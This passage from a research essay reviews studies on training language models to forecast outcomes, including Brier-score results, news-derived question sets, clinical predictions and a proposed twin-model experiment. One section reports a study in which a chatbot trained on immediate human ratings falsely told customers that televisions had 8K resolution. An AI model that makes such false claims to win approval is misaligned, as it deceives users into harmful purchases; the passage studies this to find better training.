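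Training on 5,120 examples lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211. Part of the gain may come from reduced overconfidence, since the starting score was barely better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and the gap between the model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies roughly halved. The test questions start in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so the model may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

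The forecasts were for events days to several weeks away. Turtel and colleagues don't break down the results by how far away the events were, so the study can't show whether the improvement fades over that range, let alone over five years.

Other work has used similarly short horizons. In the earlier *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions with news headlines. For Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic trained an open OpenAI model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" These questions can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so a model will learn that things happen soon unless trainers wait for every deadline.

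*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to search for its own evidence and answer forecasting questions 7 to 90 days before they resolved. It scored 0.254, narrowly beating Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, but the questions were deliberately chosen from those on which the market was undecided. Even a three-month horizon may be hard to learn from on such questions.

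Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AlphaBet*. They had a model forecast each of 1,028 events on about four dates before the outcome, and scored every forecast. They trained a comparison model on the same events with one date each. The table shows how much better the first model did on new events. Its Brier scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they run higher than for yes-or-no questions.

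| Time until the outcome | Improvement in Brier score from using several dates |
|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| Over 14 days | 0.072 |

The gain was largest for the most distant outcomes, so rewarding outcomes doesn't have to make a model short-sighted, though that group starts at only two weeks. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. The better articles it found improved forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.02. It had mostly learned to judge evidence, which is what a reader of early reports needs.

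### Fifty thousand questions from the news

The largest open collection of training questions is OpenForesight, which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They had a language model write up to three questions about each of 248,321 articles, published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. They then removed vague questions, questions with numerical answers, and hints that gave the answer away, which left 52,183 of the 744,963 candidates. When they left the hints in, training made the model worse.

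The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and its probability, rewarding both accuracy and calibration. On 302 questions about May to August 2025, the trained model was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, which is almost thirty times larger, and had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. Its probabilities also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science, so it had learned something beyond the news. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the same training questions raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

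For the long term, they checked whether forecasts about events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. For example, the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, but the detailed results in its appendix come to 15% and 4%. The appendix also shows that the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to one.

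Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy. Someone who gives a diet a 78% chance of lasting success and a 22% chance of failure is consistent, because the two add up to 100%, but the estimate is still far too optimistic.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that using only news biases the questions. The bias matters for the hypothesis because a question exists only if a journalist reported its answer. Journalists rarely report that a dam is still standing, so outcomes like that rarely become questions. About 45% of the answers are people's names and another 20% are places. Learning to predict who will become prime minister of Ukraine probably teaches a model little about the effects the new government's policies will have had by 2035.

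The whole collection cost about $3,000 to make, and the final training run took around 1,000 hours on a high-end chip, so money is not the obstacle. A similar pipeline could start from follow-up studies and official registers instead of newspapers.

### What outcomes can repair

Share-price prediction is the clearest case of training on outcomes correcting a bias in one direction. Before training, the two models Guo and colleagues tested predicted gains in 76% and 72% of cases, although only 51% of the shares rose. After training on actual returns from 2011 to 2023, they predicted gains in 55% and 54%. Their predicted moves were typically 14% and 18% of the real size before training, and 79% and 86% after it.

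Since 54% of the training cases were gains, a model could have corrected its optimism just by learning that rate. But the smaller model also got better at ranking the moves by size, and the correlation between its ranking and the real one rose from 0.06 to 0.31. So training on realised outcomes can reduce a bias and add some knowledge of individual cases, at least up to six months ahead.

Medical records come closer to the data the hypothesis requires, because they follow a person over time whether or not anything newsworthy happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, took notes from 702 hospital admissions and cut each record at a random moment before discharge. A language model wrote questions from the earlier notes, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, and answered them from the later ones. This method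 joins early reports to outcomes through the patient's record.

The method produced 6,900 questions. Training on 6,400 of them lowered a 120-billion-parameter model's Brier score on the rest from 0.199 to 0.145. Always predicting the average rate of 25% scores 0.200, about the same as the model before training. After training, the model did about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

But all the outcomes fall within the same hospital stay, so a patient who dies a week after going home counts as a survivor. The questions are also about what will happen to a patient, not what a treatment changed. Researchers could easily extend the design to countries that keep lifelong health records. They could cut the record off at an operation and ask about the patient's health ten years later, with similar patients who had no operation as a comparison group.

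### Ratings that come too early

Post-training on people's ratings may also make models short-sighted, possibly more than pretraining text does, because people usually rate advice before anyone can know whether it was good. Even a model with perfectly balanced knowledge of long-run outcomes could learn from these ratings to give answers that please people at the time.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, but the customer couldn't, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose the better conversation in each pair. In one version, it chose right after the purchase decision. In the other, it first saw the simulated outcome of the decision, such as whether the television met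 the requirement.

When customers gave their ratings on the spot, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight truthfully said that none of the televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. True utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on the price.

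| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. Anyone who looked only at the first row would have missed the damage.

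This is good evidence that early ratings can teach a model to promise too much, but not evidence about slow consequences, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled on the day of purchase. The models are also small and old, and developers today have other ways of discouraging false claims.

Simulated outcomes helped even when the chatbot's own model supplied the simulation. Liang and colleagues explain that, in ordinary rating, a chatbot can raise its score by making the customer expect a better outcome. The chatbot's sales talk can't affect a simulator that never sees it, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

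The argument covers dishonesty but not ignorance. Suppose the simulator has learned from text that over-represents successes, and predicts that 71% of diet programmes will be succeeding after five years. If a success earns the chatbot +1 and a failure −1, recommending a programme earns an average of +0.42 in the simulation. At the true success rate of 20%, it would earn −0.60. Training would push an honest chatbot towards bad advice, and running more simulations would strengthen that push.

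Simulators also have trouble with long chains of events. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens in text-based games and a business simulation up to ten or twenty steps ahead. When a model built each prediction on its previous one, a false fact inserted at the start stayed in the predictions. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model list the changes at every step in a single answer. In a separate test, theirs was the only model whose predictions changed reliably when the planned actions changed. This matters because a chatbot can't learn which advice is better from a simulator that predicts much the same future whatever the user does.

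Simulated outcomes could still make a model use knowledge it already has. For example, models that recognise a hyperinflation but extrapolate it anyway might benefit from having to simulate how it ends. But if the knowledge is missing from the training text, a model needs real outcomes to learn it.

### Why ten-year outcomes are scarce

Developers could reward a model for correct ten-year forecasts by waiting ten years to see the outcomes, or by using old data, where the outcomes are already known. Waiting is impractical because developers replace their models every few months. Using old data has three problems.

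There are fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Programmes that begin in the same year go through the same recessions and the same fashions, so their outcomes move together. For n cases whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent cases is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the outcomes of 1,000 programmes have a correlation of only 0.05, they provide about as much information as 20 independent programmes. A model trained on them could learn how things went in one decade as if it were a general rule. This is less of a problem with news questions that resolve within weeks, because each month brings new circumstances.

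The second problem is contamination. Ten-year outcomes known today come from actions taken in 2016 or earlier, and current models were trained on text about both. If a model can get the reward by recalling the outcome, training will strengthen its recall instead of its judgement.

Models with earlier cutoffs avoid this. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a family of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, and *SciTBERT* (2026) presents separate models for 2013 to 2025. *SciTBERT* dates each document by the latest time it could have been written, a cautious rule that keeps out pages revised after the cutoff. A 2014 model could be trained on ten-year outcomes that it hadn't already read about. But the largest text-writing model in the first family was trained on only 21 billion tokens, and *SciTBERT* fills in missing words rather than writing answers, so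 neither could reason about a policy as current models do. The vintage models with cutoffs in the early twentieth century allow longer delays but are similarly weak.

Old outcomes may also no longer apply. Ten-year results for diets started in 2010 come mostly from a time before effective weight-loss injections were common. A model that learned those results perfectly would still need to work out how the injections change the outcomes of dieting, which it can't learn from the labels.

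Trials with unpublished follow-ups, like those Bernard used to test forecasters, avoid the contamination. There are enough of them for a small test but far too few for training.

### Twin models

The approaches above change the data or the reward, but they don't show whether a lack of retrospective text caused the problem. Researchers could test this by training models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens, with different amounts of retrospective text.

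The researchers would take text from before the end of 2016, dated as cautiously as in *SciTBERT*, and use a classifier to mark passages that report an outcome more than a year after the action. One model would train on all of this text, and a second would train on the same text with the marked passages replaced by others of similar quality from the same kinds of source. Without the replacements, the second model would lose many of its books and journals, and any decline might reflect worse text in general. To test selective reporting, a third model would train on text that keeps only the marked passages whose late outcomes were successes.

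The filter has to catch nearly all retrospective passages. If they make up 1% of 100 billion tokens, a classifier that misses one in twenty leaves 50 million tokens of hindsight in the twin's training text. That is enough for thousands of follow-up reports, and a model may need only a few good sources.

For the test, researchers would collect perhaps 400 actions from 2016 with outcomes on record after three months, one year, five years and ten years. Trials with comparison groups would be best. No document about these particular actions would appear in any model's training text. Each model would answer with and without a stated delay, by assigning probabilities to the same set of possible outcomes. The main result would be

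gap(d) = error of the twin without hindsight at delay d − error of the full model at delay d

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should grow with the delay, and the twin's errors should lean towards the three-month results. A gap of the same size at every delay would suggest that the twin is just a worse model. If there were no gap, general principles might be making up for the missing histories, or both models might be too weak to forecast anything. Comparing both models with a table of earlier outcomes for similar actions would help to distinguish these two explanations. The pandemic would disrupt many of the five-year outcomes, but this would affect all the models.

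If the difference between two models' Brier scores on a single action has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 400 actions give a standard error of 0.01. Training runs also differ by chance, so each version would need about four runs. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 400 hours on one high-end chip. All twelve runs would take about 5,000 hours, a quarter of what Chandak and colleagues used for their whole project. Marking the passages would probably take more work than the training. A model this small might show no effect where a larger one would, and repeating the experiment with seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens would take about seventy times as much computing.

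Once the models exist, it would take little extra work to train each of them on news questions that resolve within weeks and then repeat the test. If that narrowed the gap at five and ten years, developers could improve long-range judgement without waiting for long-range outcomes, but they would need the histories if it narrowed the gap only at three months.
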